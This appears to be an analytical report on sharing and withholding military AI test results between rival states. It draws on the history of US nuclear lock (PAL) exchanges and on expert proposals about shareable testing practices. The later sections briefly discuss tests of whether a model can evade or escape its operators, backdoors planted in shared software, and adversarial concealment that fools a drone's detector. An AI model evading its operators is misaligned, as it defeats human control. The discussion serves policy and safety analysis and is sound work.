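A state can reveal information even by asking for help. If its officers keep asking how to test a thermal camera against vehicles with cold engines, the other state may infer that the officers' own camera detects such vehicles poorly. A request for the winter test set suggests a winter deployment. Some projects can't begin without such disclosures. Bucknall and colleagues observe that two states trying to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to their infrastructure might each have to describe that infrastructure to the other.

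Both sides therefore have an incentive to ask vague questions and give vague answers. That protects their systems, but too much vagueness makes the conversation useless to both.

### How harmless facts add up

Suppose the army never publishes its results by type of cover, only overall scores. It reports that the drone found 82% of vehicles in a spring trial where one vehicle in five was under the cover, and 69% in an autumn trial where two in five were. Neither report gives the detection rate for covered vehicles. But if x is the rate in the open and y the rate under cover, anyone with both reports can write:

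0.8x + 0.2y = 82

0.6x + 0.4y = 69

The only solution is x = 95 and y = 30, which is the line the army withheld. Real reports would contain random error, which this calculation magnifies. An error of one point in each score could move the estimate for covered vehicles by up to seven points, but an opponent who calculated 37% would still know to buy the cover.

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a system's design when combined. Suppose a contract notice mentions a thermal camera, a job advertisement lists experience of Arctic operations, and the supplier's engineers name their base model in a conference paper. A reader could infer that the system is a drone with a heat sensor, intended for the far north and built on a model that anyone can download.

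Under the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), American officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. NASA has adopted the rule almost word for word in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013).

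The rule is hard to apply because the official who clears the autumn report may never have seen the spring one, and an ally or supplier may have published the missing information. If officials apply the rule too readily, it could justify hiding almost anything, and classification specialists disagree about when a collection of unclassified facts deserves protection.

### What classification and export controls restrict

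Several of the categories in Executive Order 13526 fit AI tests, though the order doesn't mention them. Officials may classify information about weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that bear on national security, but only if they expect its unauthorized release to cause damage that they can identify or describe. The drone's 30% result and the photograph taken through the hangar door easily fit these criteria, but a statement that the army tests under concealment probably doesn't. The order forbids officials to classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret.

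An agency can classify one table in a report without classifying the rest. The order requires agencies to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so the army could release its test procedure and hold back the scores. If officials can't set an earlier date, secrecy normally lasts ten years, and they may extend it to 25. Either period is long for a model that engineers retrain every few months, although a weakness can survive several rounds of retraining.

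Unclassified information may still be subject to export controls. Bucknall and colleagues write that academics who work with partners in rival countries may have to check those partners against sanctions lists. They may also need to consult the US Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. A separate set of US rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers defence equipment and the technical data needed to develop or test it. Under these rules, helping foreigners test such equipment is a "defense service" that normally needs government approval.

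An American engineer who spends a week helping a foreign army test its armed drone may need a licence even if she hands over no documents. A public manual on general testing methods is much easier to share, because American export regulations exclude information already in the public domain. American policy is generally to refuse approval for China and Russia, so the law pushes exchanges with those countries towards published and general material.

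### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also hides flaws from the people who could fix them. If only six testers know about the 30% result, crews will assume there are no tanks in the field when no boxes appear on the screen. The supplier won't collect pictures of covered vehicles, and an ally that uses the same base model won't check its own drones. An opponent may still discover the weakness by experimenting with a collection of stand-ins, as the results from Mamede and colleagues suggest, and the army would then learn of it through its losses.

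Officials may also have selfish reasons for secrecy. Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to an agency. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 out of concern about excessive secrecy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Neither measure shows how often officials hide bad test results, but a programme manager whose drone finds three in ten covered vehicles has both a security reason and a career reason to keep the figure quiet.

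Governments have largely accepted that they must disclose flaws in ordinary software to get them repaired. The White House order that keeps the AI benchmarks secret also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily, to find vulnerabilities and distribute patches. An equivalent for military models would be harder to run, because retraining is slower and less certain to work than patching, and each warning would be useful to an enemy for longer.

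Fenaux and colleagues reasonably hold that security shouldn't depend on obscurity alone but that obscurity often helps. How much it helps the drone depends on the cause of the failure. If the model was trained on too few pictures of covered vehicles, engineers can collect more and retrain it, so hiding the failure from the supplier prolongs the weakness. If the cover blocks the light and heat the camera needs, retraining won't help, and the secret is worth keeping until the army has a better sensor.

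The army doesn't have to tell a rival in either case. Its crews, supplier and closest allies can do most of the repair work, while other states learn only that it tests under concealment. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but crews at least need the figure, because they decide every day whether to treat a field as empty.

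## How did the United States share nuclear weapon safeguards with other states?

An army can keep its drone's failure figures secret and still want its rival to have better control over its own weapons. American governments were in that position with nuclear weapons for decades and acted inconsistently. They told the Soviet Union about their coded locks in the early 1960s, refused to share such locks with China and Pakistan, and worked with Russia on warhead security for more than ten years.

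Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain the difference in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares these four cases using archives and 20 interviews. He argues that the outcome depends on the safeguard as well as on the politics. A government can pass on a simple safeguard as an idea, but a complex one has to be shared through people who already know and trust each other.

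### What the locks did

The permissive action link (PAL), which NSCAI took as its precedent, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Soldiers can guard and move the weapon, but they cannot arm it without a code that their government withholds until it decides to use the weapon.

American officials first wanted permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, because they were worried about their own allies. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, record fears of "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". An inspection team had found an allied pilot on a runway in Europe, sitting in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission,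 and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan for locking them. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962), he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American troops held.

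The earliest locks were simple, and some were mechanical combination locks with three digits. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive lists types ranging from these, through four-digit electromechanical switches, to a 12-digit switch that accepts several different codes and stops working after too many wrong guesses. A thief who tried one code every five seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 14 hours, but trying every 12-digit code would take about 158,000 years, even if the switch never stopped working.

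A longer code doesn't help against a thief who tries to bypass the lock, so designers put later PALs deep inside the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if anyone tampered with it. This made PALs much more secure but also much harder to share. An American could describe a combination lock on the outside of a bomb without mentioning what was inside, but could hardly explain a later PAL in detail without revealing something about the warhead.

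The United States was slow to use its own invention. When fighting broke out between two NATO members in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller American weapons still had no PAL, and in 1981 about half of those in Europe still had mechanical locks. According to a well-known story, the Air Force also set the secret code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that the story confuses PALs with other control systems, such as those that block a launch without locking the warhead. Either way, even with a perfect description of the lock, a rival would still have had to choose a sensible code and persuade its generals to accept the lock.

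American commanders resisted PALs at first. They came round because they could disperse locked weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American safeguards in a public speech in December 1962, hoping that Soviet officials would take notice. American scientists raised the subject again in 1963 at a conference of Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures who meet informally to reduce the risk of war.

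Ding argues that this was enough because the lock was so simple. The weapon has a coded lock, and the code is kept somewhere else. Soviet engineers had built hydrogen bombs, so they could make a combination lock without American drawings or help from Americans visiting their weapons plants.

The speech posed very little risk to the United States, because a thief who knows that a weapon has a lock still needs the code. By contrast, revealing that netting hides tanks from the drone would give an enemy everything it needs to hide its own. The United States also didn't have to negotiate with anyone to give the speech, which came two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when an agreement on almost any nuclear subject would have been hard to reach.

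The speech's effect is less clear. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks to its weapons, but its leaders had always kept a close watch on their armed forces and might have wanted such locks anyway. McNaughton's listeners could adopt the idea without acknowledging it, which made it easier to accept but also makes the speech's influence harder to trace.

### China, 1990–99

In 1982, well before the years that Ding studies, China asked for American help with PALs, which by then were no longer simple locks. Agnew, who had left Los Alamos, received the request while visiting Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, as a private citizen, and he took it back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

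This story comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted, and the legal reason for it looks weak. The treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, but China already counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had exploded its first bomb in 1964.

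American weapon scientists made nine visits to China between 1990 and 1999, and the Chinese again asked about PALs. In June 1990 a party of five saw Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Only two of the five were full-time weapon scientists. The other three had links with American intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew this. The Chinese apparently judged that they would learn enough from the contact to accept being studied.

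In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict handling rules. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which requires that a warhead not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. They also lacked the newer explosives that are much harder to set off accidentally. Handling rules don't help much if a lorry crashes and burns, or against terrorists, who wouldn't follow them.

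Hecker recommended cooperation in four areas, including the safety of the weapons themselves. He wanted to begin with basic science because he thought it was the best place to build trust. The State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Much of Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

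The narrower programme led to a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. Washington had chosen a subject that was safe to discuss, but the Americans had lost their close contact with the Chinese weapon designers. Hu Side, who had led China's weapons laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting materials and related tasks.

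In the Cox report of 1999, a US House of Representatives committee formed to investigate the transfer of satellite and missile technology concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets through espionage, but thought it more likely that China had used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to consider how the laboratory contacts might improve safety and control over weapons. According to Hecker, nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and the programme stopped.

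Attempts to restart the cooperation failed over the wording of a letter. A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, wanted the United States to state in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but never to "beneficial". The laboratories resumed work with Chinese civilian institutes, and in 2016 a joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing. Competition between the two governments has since derailed official contact on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. However, experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

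### Pakistan, 1998–2003

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of one. The United States gave Pakistan a package of basic security help worth about $100 million, but did not include PALs.

Both governments had reasons to hold back. An American engineer who taught Pakistanis to build a modern PAL into a warhead might have revealed something about American warheads, and would have needed to know a lot about Pakistani ones. The Pakistanis feared a "kill switch", a hidden feature that would let the Americans disable Pakistan's weapons, and a donor cannot easily prove that no such feature exists. An army that receives a foreign testing simulator has the same worry about backdoors, but it can keep using its own tests, while a country that fitted a lock with a kill switch might have no deterrent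 at all.

The treaty objection was also much stronger for Pakistan than it had been for China. Pakistan had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not count as a nuclear-weapon state under it, so the United States could not easily help with the weapons themselves. Fences, guards and training raised fewer difficulties because they don't require anyone to open a warhead, and the weapons' owner can see for itself what a fence does.

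### Russia, 1994–2007

American and Russian weapon scientists had worked together before they began to discuss the security of warheads. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of checking a treaty limit on the size of tests. Scientists who had spent their careers on opposing weapons had to agree on instruments, cables and procedures, and each side could see whether the other kept to those agreements.

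When the Soviet Union broke up three years later, the Americans had urgent reasons to worry about its weapons, and some already knew whom to ask. Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. In 1994 the two governments set up the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let their experts discuss subjects that neither government would have raised in public.

One product was TOBOS, a container-monitoring system that Russia built with help from American experts. This dealt with the problem that had troubled the Pakistanis, because Russian engineers knew what was in the system and did not need to search a foreign device for a kill switch. The Americans also did not have to hand over a design of their own.

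Ding uses the case to explain why sharing complex safeguards requires personal contact. Part of what an engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which cannot be fully written down. For example, the manual for a container with a tamper alarm can list the sensors, but an experienced engineer also knows which readings come from a rough road or a cold night, and how many false alarms the guards will tolerate before they switch the alarm off. People learn this by watching each other work and asking questions, which each side will permit only if it trusts the visitors.

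Secrecy rules still kept the experts from sharing much of what they knew. Ding describes a workaround called negative guidance, in which one side explains what it is planning and the other side's experts say only whether it is on the right track. If Russian engineers proposed a certain kind of seal, an American could tell them not to waste their time on it without revealing what kind the Americans used.

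Such answers still reveal some information. If the engineers are considering eight designs and one is right, they can find it with three well-chosen yes-or-no questions, because each answer can halve the number of remaining designs. Twenty answers could identify one design among more than a million. In practice, experts can refuse a question, and many questions don't divide the possibilities so evenly. But a laboratory that allows negative guidance should still record every answer it gives, much as an army should compare its autumn test report with its spring one.

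The method also works best when the two sides are nearly equal in skill. The team seeking advice has to produce a plausible design before the adviser can comment on it, and understand why a "no" might be right. It also has to trust the adviser, who could encourage it to pursue a bad idea. Russian weapon scientists could check such advice with their own tests.

### Is trust the right explanation?

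| Case | Safeguard at issue | Earlier joint work | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple coded lock | Very little | The idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Modern PALs | Visits, but little on weapons | No PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs | Very little | Basic security aid, no PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex warhead security | Substantial, from 1988 | Expert help with systems Russia built |

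The four cases fit Ding's explanation well, but there are only four, and only one involves a simple lock. Of the other three, only Russia had done substantial joint work with the Americans, so the evidence for the claim about trust is one success and two refusals. The United States was the donor each time, so the cases don't show whether Britain or France would have done the same. Some of the evidence also comes from interviews, and scientists who took part in an exchange may tend to believe that their friendships were decisive.

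A simpler explanation also fits the table, in which Moscow got help both times and Beijing and Islamabad did not. Moscow had by far the largest arsenal of the three, so an accident or theft there was a greater danger to Americans. It also had less to gain from American secrets, and a government worried about how much a rival will gain should find it easier to help an equal. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn".

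*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) supports this view. McDonnell's study for CNA, an American research organisation, covers three other nuclear cases from the early Cold War: Eisenhower's failed proposal for mutual surveillance flights, the nuclear test moratorium that collapsed in 1961, and the understanding on NATO's weapons that opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He finds that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think in the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. He identifies nuclear safety and security as an area where neither side has to gain much more than the other.

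His third condition matters less for PALs, because a state that learns about locks and doesn't use them mostly harms itself, whereas a state that promises to stop testing can gain by cheating. The donor may never find out whether the locks are in place, but it has given up little. The warning about gains applies more directly. McDonnell advises governments to keep inspections from turning into intelligence collection, a standard the party that visited Lop Nur in 1990 would have had trouble meeting.

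Hecker mostly blames politics in his account of China. He describes more than a decade of friendly contact before the programme began, Chinese scientists who were eager to discuss the safety of their weapons, and officials in Washington who wouldn't allow it. If he is right, the scientists trusted each other enough to go further, but their governments did not. He is not a neutral witness, since it was his programme, but much of what he reports is specific and would be hard to make up, including the general who demanded the word "beneficial".

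The two explanations overlap. Hecker thought the scientists would have to work together on easier subjects before they could discuss weapon safety, which is roughly Ding's argument. His story also shows that a government can prevent trust from forming by controlling who meets and what they discuss, and that trust between scientists can't protect a programme from a scandal about something else. The most likely interpretation of all four cases is that personal trust makes a complex exchange possible once the governments want it, but does little when they don't.

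China may have obtained PALs even though the United States refused to help. In 1994, the Los Alamos scientists suspected that Russia might already have helped China with them. They were guessing, but the Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories did begin to cooperate in the early 1990s and, according to Hecker, still do. It is also unclear how much any of this help reduced the danger, because no state has ever had an accidental nuclear explosion, whether or not it received American advice.

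### Is there a "PAL for AI"?

A "PAL for AI" is a safeguard that a government could give to a rival because it would make the rival's AI safer without making it more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the nuclear precedent and suggests that the United States may again want to keep its competitors safer out of self-interest. It also warns against advancing China's AI in the process, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer topics than technical ones.

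A lock much like the one from 1962 would work on an armed drone. The drone's owner could require a coded command before the weapon arms, and keep the code from the crew on the border. But the lock would not change the drone's model, which would still confuse tractors with tanks once someone entered the code.

A government could not share assurance for the model by handing over a single part, because assurance consists of data checks, trials, operator training, defences against tampering, and retesting after each change, and each is worth much less without the others. Many of these also improve performance, as some nuclear safety work did. In 1994, China told American visitors that it needed a few more tests to make its weapons safer. Hecker, citing a recent history by Hui Zhang, reports that this final series produced warheads that were lighter and smaller as well as safer. A better detector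 could likewise make a drone more capable as well as safer, whereas a lock would not improve its performance.

These exchanges also took years to arrange, which would be a problem for military AI. Six years passed between the Joint Verification Experiment and the exchange on warhead security, and Los Alamos had been receiving Chinese scientists for 16 years before the laboratories got permission for a joint programme. An army may retrain its drone's detector every few months, so by the time the experts trusted each other enough to discuss a particular weakness, the model with that weakness would probably no longer be in use. Any exchange that takes this long to arrange would have to cover methods that remain useful after a model is replaced.

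But a rival may value methods most. Hecker believes that the Chinese visitors were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in facts about particular weapons, because working methods stay useful after such facts go out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines, largely from what the United States had published. A government that shares its testing methods while keeping its test results secret protects its own drones, but it may still give rivals the more lasting advantage.

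The nuclear exchanges took place between state laboratories, so the experts worked for the governments and could travel once both governments agreed to a visit. Much of the knowledge about military AI belongs to companies, which have customers and trade secrets to protect and may not own the models they adapt. Before Hecker's trip in October 1994, a Chinese physicist advised him to come as either a scientist or an official, and not to mix the two. An engineer from an AI company would be neither, and her employer might be competing with her hosts for sales.

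Finally, everyone in the four nuclear cases knew roughly who was ahead. The United States had the most experience with safeguards, and the others were asking for it. With AI, a state that offers advice may find that its rival tests some systems better than it does, and both sides keep too much secret for either to be sure. This need not make an exchange harder, because each side would have something to learn, as the Americans and Russians did, and neither would have to be only the student. But the American habit of asking what "we" should give "them" would be a poor guide to how such an exchange would go.

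RAND's advice to start with protocols and incident reports would avoid most of the technical risk, but it would also resemble the programme that the State Department approved for China, which kept to safe subjects and lost touch with the weapon designers. RAND thinks that contact between experts now may decide whether cooperation is possible later, so it would matter a good deal who came to the meetings. If only protocol specialists came, each state would still not know the people who train and test the other's models when it needed to call them about a drone.

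## Which practices can be shared at an acceptable risk?

A government that sends engineers to meet a rival's engineers has to tell its own team what they may discuss. Telling them only to avoid secrets is not enough, because individually harmless facts can together reveal a secret, and a practice that was never secret can still improve the rival's weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest checking a proposed exchange for four risks. The joint work may advance AI everywhere, including dangerous AI. It may help the rival catch up. It may expose other sensitive information, such as how a country's computer networks are laid out. It may also give a dishonest partner a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software.

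### Which kinds of joint work are easier?

The same researchers rated four kinds of joint work against these risks: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They use "verification" to mean technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. This is broader than a tester's use of the word, which means comparing a system with its specification. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, infrastructure is shared computers and software, and evaluations are methods for measuring what a model can do.

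| Kind of work | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

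Protocols ranked lowest in risk because writing one mostly means recording what every party already knows, and no party needs access to another's systems. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a harmful model. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for cooperation, but they don't advise against cooperating in the other two areas.

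These ratings are judgements and cover only the risks of sharing, not the benefits. For example, a protocol that contains only common knowledge is safe to share but may teach other states nothing new.

The risk also varies a good deal within each kind of work. General software for running evaluations counts as infrastructure, yet the researchers think sharing it would probably reveal nothing sensitive. Their examples are Inspect, from Britain's AISI, and Singapore's Project Moonshot. An international network of AI safety institutes has used both in a trial of joint testing.

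Even protocols carry some risk, because states and companies try to write standards that suit themselves. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say this has given China a justification for imposing standards on foreign companies after Chinese firms and officials had largely pushed those standards through a UN telecommunications body. They regard such misuse as the exception. An army could try something similar by proposing a test that its own drones pass easily.

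### What changes when the system is a weapon

Bucknall and colleagues assessed research on AI safety in general, and some of their reassurances are weaker for weapons. They suggest that rivals who want to work together on evaluations can choose harmless subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased text, and avoid the subject of cyberattacks. An army has few harmless subjects, because almost any test of the reconnaissance drone measures how well it finds things that somebody may then attack.

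Their low risk ratings for verification depend on limiting checks to facts that all parties already know. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let others photograph their territory from the air using certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But rival armies know few facts about each other's drones. To confirm that a drone carries the model that passed its tests, an inspector would need access to the drone and would see much more than the model. Verifying weapons therefore probably carries at least a moderate risk of exposing secrets.

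Rivals' interests also differ more over military AI than over civilian AI. Most governments would like a rival's chatbot to refuse to help a terrorist, but none wants a rival's drone to spot its tanks under camouflage netting. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of helping the rival in particular as minimal or slightly higher for every kind of work, but because of these differing interests, that risk ought to weigh most heavily when the system is a weapon.

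Protocols keep their low rating best, because a general rule about test rigour applies equally well to a drone and a chatbot.

### The 22 practices

The 22 testing practices from the track 2 dialogue are the closest thing to such a protocol for military AI. The experts finished the paper in December 2024, according to CNAS, and worked on it as academics. Earlier meetings in the series included former officials with military, diplomatic and intelligence backgrounds, and some participants came from Russia.

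DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports on what appears to be the same dialogue, seven months before the paper was finished. It relies on American participants, so it lacks the Chinese view of these meetings. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's former AI chief, recalled that the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. For instance, where the Americans wrote "system", the Chinese might write a word that translates as "platform".

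Another American, an anonymous former senior official, described a role-playing exercise about two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot, and the first country insists that the algorithm made a mistake. The players soon saw that nobody would believe this unless that country had done a lot of visible work on safety beforehand. The official said the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

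The group found it harder to agree on acceptable error rates. A Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level and suggested that one American might die as a result. The former official thought the participant might have been joking, but the exchange was tense. The finished practices contain no error rates.

Ten of the 22 practices in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* deal with design, five with deployment, and seven with standards, incidents and confidence-building. The experts agreed that testing should continue until a system is retired, and that an army should retest a system before moving it to a different environment. They want test data to come from conditions as close as possible to real operations, with synthetic data filling the gaps, and results to reach the commanders responsible for the system. If a weapon or an important decision aid includes a language model, its errors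 must stay within "negligible limits", which each state would have to specify. Until states have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle and pause to review new systems whose effects are uncertain or disputed.

Little in the list would surprise an American tester, and much of it resembles the guidebook on AI-enabled systems that the Department of Defense cleared for unlimited public release two months later. The Americans therefore gave away very little by agreeing to the list. They gained Chinese experts' written agreement to it, though none of those experts could commit the Chinese army.

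The experts say states should consider publishing documentation standards and the criteria for test rigour and accident severity. They also list policy and doctrine for designing military AI systems, criteria for reducing risks in safety-critical parts, standards and procedures for legal reviews, and procedures for including AI risks in the overall assessment of a weapon's risks.

This list includes no scores, test images or weaknesses. The request for legal review procedures is also modest, since a state can meet it and still keep each review private. But the list applies only "where possible given national security considerations", so a state could publish very little and still claim to follow it.

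Investigating accidents to agreed standards may be the most useful practice for rivals. The former official told DefenseScoop that neither China nor the United States was likely to let the other's investigators examine its military accidents. The group therefore wanted standards that would let each side trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The final text lists questions that such standards might settle, including which accidents count, whether anyone from outside the country takes part in the investigation, and how much to publish, but leaves them all open. Even so, a government whose drone had fired across a border would be easier to believe if it had published its investigation rules years earlier and then followed them.

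### What the 22 practices leave out

Cybersecurity gets much less attention than reliability. The experts ask states to protect the custody and provenance of data, expect enemies to try to deceive a model, use red teams, and remember that a system that learns in service is more exposed to cyberattack. CNAS's summary of the longer white paper adds tests for attacks on datasets and models. But the 22 practices don't include protecting model weights, checking suppliers, controlling who may change the software, or warning others about a newly discovered flaw.

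The experts don't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that each side might prefer the other's networks to stay open to its own spies. Another is that cybersecurity is harder to discuss without describing one's own defences. Reliability was probably easier to finish in two years.

No government appears to have publicly adopted the practices. They may have had some indirect influence, since the American participants met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to report back afterwards. The experts invite governments to consider which practices could become politically or legally binding. Binding rules look distant, because states held their first informal UN exchanges on military AI only in June 2026, and GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the great powers are reluctant to make joint rules.

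A similar two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts, convened by the mediation organisation Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, produced a draft code of conduct for military AI. Agreement among experts therefore seems fairly easy to repeat, but getting governments to adopt what they agree on is harder.

### What experts can talk about

In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without revealing how to build dangerous AI or how advanced their own country's systems were. They considered advanced AI in general, not weapons in particular. Many of the subjects they recommend don't require unpublished information. For example, experts can compare their countries' regulations or discuss published research on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

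Discussing a safe subject can still reveal sensitive information. If a speaker mentions that a developer has started red-teaming its models for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that the models have nearly acquired it. Similarly, an army that published a new procedure for testing drone swarms would suggest to its rivals that it had a swarm to test. It could avoid this by writing the procedure for uncrewed aircraft in general, or by publishing it long before it needed the procedure.

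Guest and Williams would rather share tests of whether a model can evade its operators than tests of whether it can help with an attack. A rival could use tests of offensive abilities to develop those abilities, but it would have much less use for a model that escapes its operators.

The drone's tests divide in a similar way. Some measure control, such as whether the drone obeys an order to return or stays inside a boundary. If a rival learned to run those tests, its drones would be easier to call back but not much better at finding tanks. But each army should keep its results secret, because anyone planning to jam the drone could use them to learn what it does when it loses its radio link.

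Some technical subjects that look safe to share for AI in general are less safe to share for weapons. Guest and Williams recommend anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system meets an unusual input or behaves strangely, because it adds a safeguard without adding much capability. But an enemy who knew what triggered the drone's alarm could set it off deliberately to force the drone into its fallback mode.

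Their suggestion of multi-agent safety, the study of how separate AI systems interact, suits weapons better. In the "flash crash" of 2010, fairly simple trading programs reacted to one another and caused financial harm. Armed drones from two countries could do something similar at a border, and neither country could prevent it alone.

RAND is warier of technical subjects, and its January 2025 commentary gives examples of safety techniques with other uses. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and they can use the same technique to teach it American values or Communist Party ideology. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to provide evidence of safety, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

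RAND also compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials likewise feared that PALs would give Pakistan enough confidence to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, and that the overall risk would rise. RAND concedes that cooperation on nontechnical subjects can have the same effect, so discussing procedures instead of models doesn't remove the problem.

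RAND sees some truth in the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter. That argument is convincing for ways of building better models but weaker for testing procedures, since the Pentagon has already published many of its own. RAND also thinks Americans could learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required companies to report incidents in some form.

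In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) instead want the two governments to exchange technical best practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiating a deal. They want technical experts to attend along with senior officials, and they would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda.

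Whether a subject is technical may matter less than this disagreement suggests. A pass mark for the drone is a single number that anybody can understand, but it could reveal which targets the army cares about most. Standards for digitally signing software are highly technical, but anyone can download one. It is more useful to ask what happens to a practice once an opponent knows about it.

### A test from cryptography

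Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, answered that question for military codes in 1883. He argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns the method, so that only the key needs to be secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

Modern encryption is designed to stay secure even when everything but the key is public. In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new encryption standard. It published the 15 designs it accepted and let researchers, including the competing teams, try to break them. In 2000 it chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Anyone can read how AES works. Its shortest key has 128 binary digits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them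 all.

Banks and armies in rival countries can therefore use the same standard without trusting one another. Each keeps its own keys and can replace a lost one almost immediately. Bucknall and colleagues see this as a precedent for protecting model weights. They suggest that countries could develop shared standards, including for tamper-resistant devices that hold keys, while each organisation keeps its own security arrangements confidential.

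Openness also offers some protection against a dishonest partner. In 2006 NIST published a random number generation method that the National Security Agency had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in it could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. Outsiders could find the danger because the method was public, but NIST did not drop it until 2014, seven years after the warning. The risk of harm through a shared protocol can therefore be larger than Bucknall and colleagues' rating implies. States that adopt a common test for drones should have their own experts look for similar hidden weaknesses.

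Several practices for military AI pass Kerckhoffs's test. An army can announce that it signs every model file, because a forger would still need the signing key. It can also announce that it keeps a separate set of test images, though the images, like the key, must stay secret. If the company that built the model obtains them, the army can collect others, but this takes much longer than making a new key. Randomized smoothing passes within its narrow limits, because its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how it works.

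Most defences against deceptive inputs fail, and none has survived years of attack as the AES encryption standard has. The drone's weakness to one kind of cover shows why. If an opponent has 12 kinds of cover and only one hides a tank from the model, the only secret is which one. That is less than four bits of information, compared with 128 for the shortest AES key, and an opponent who had recovered a drone could test all 12 covers in a day.

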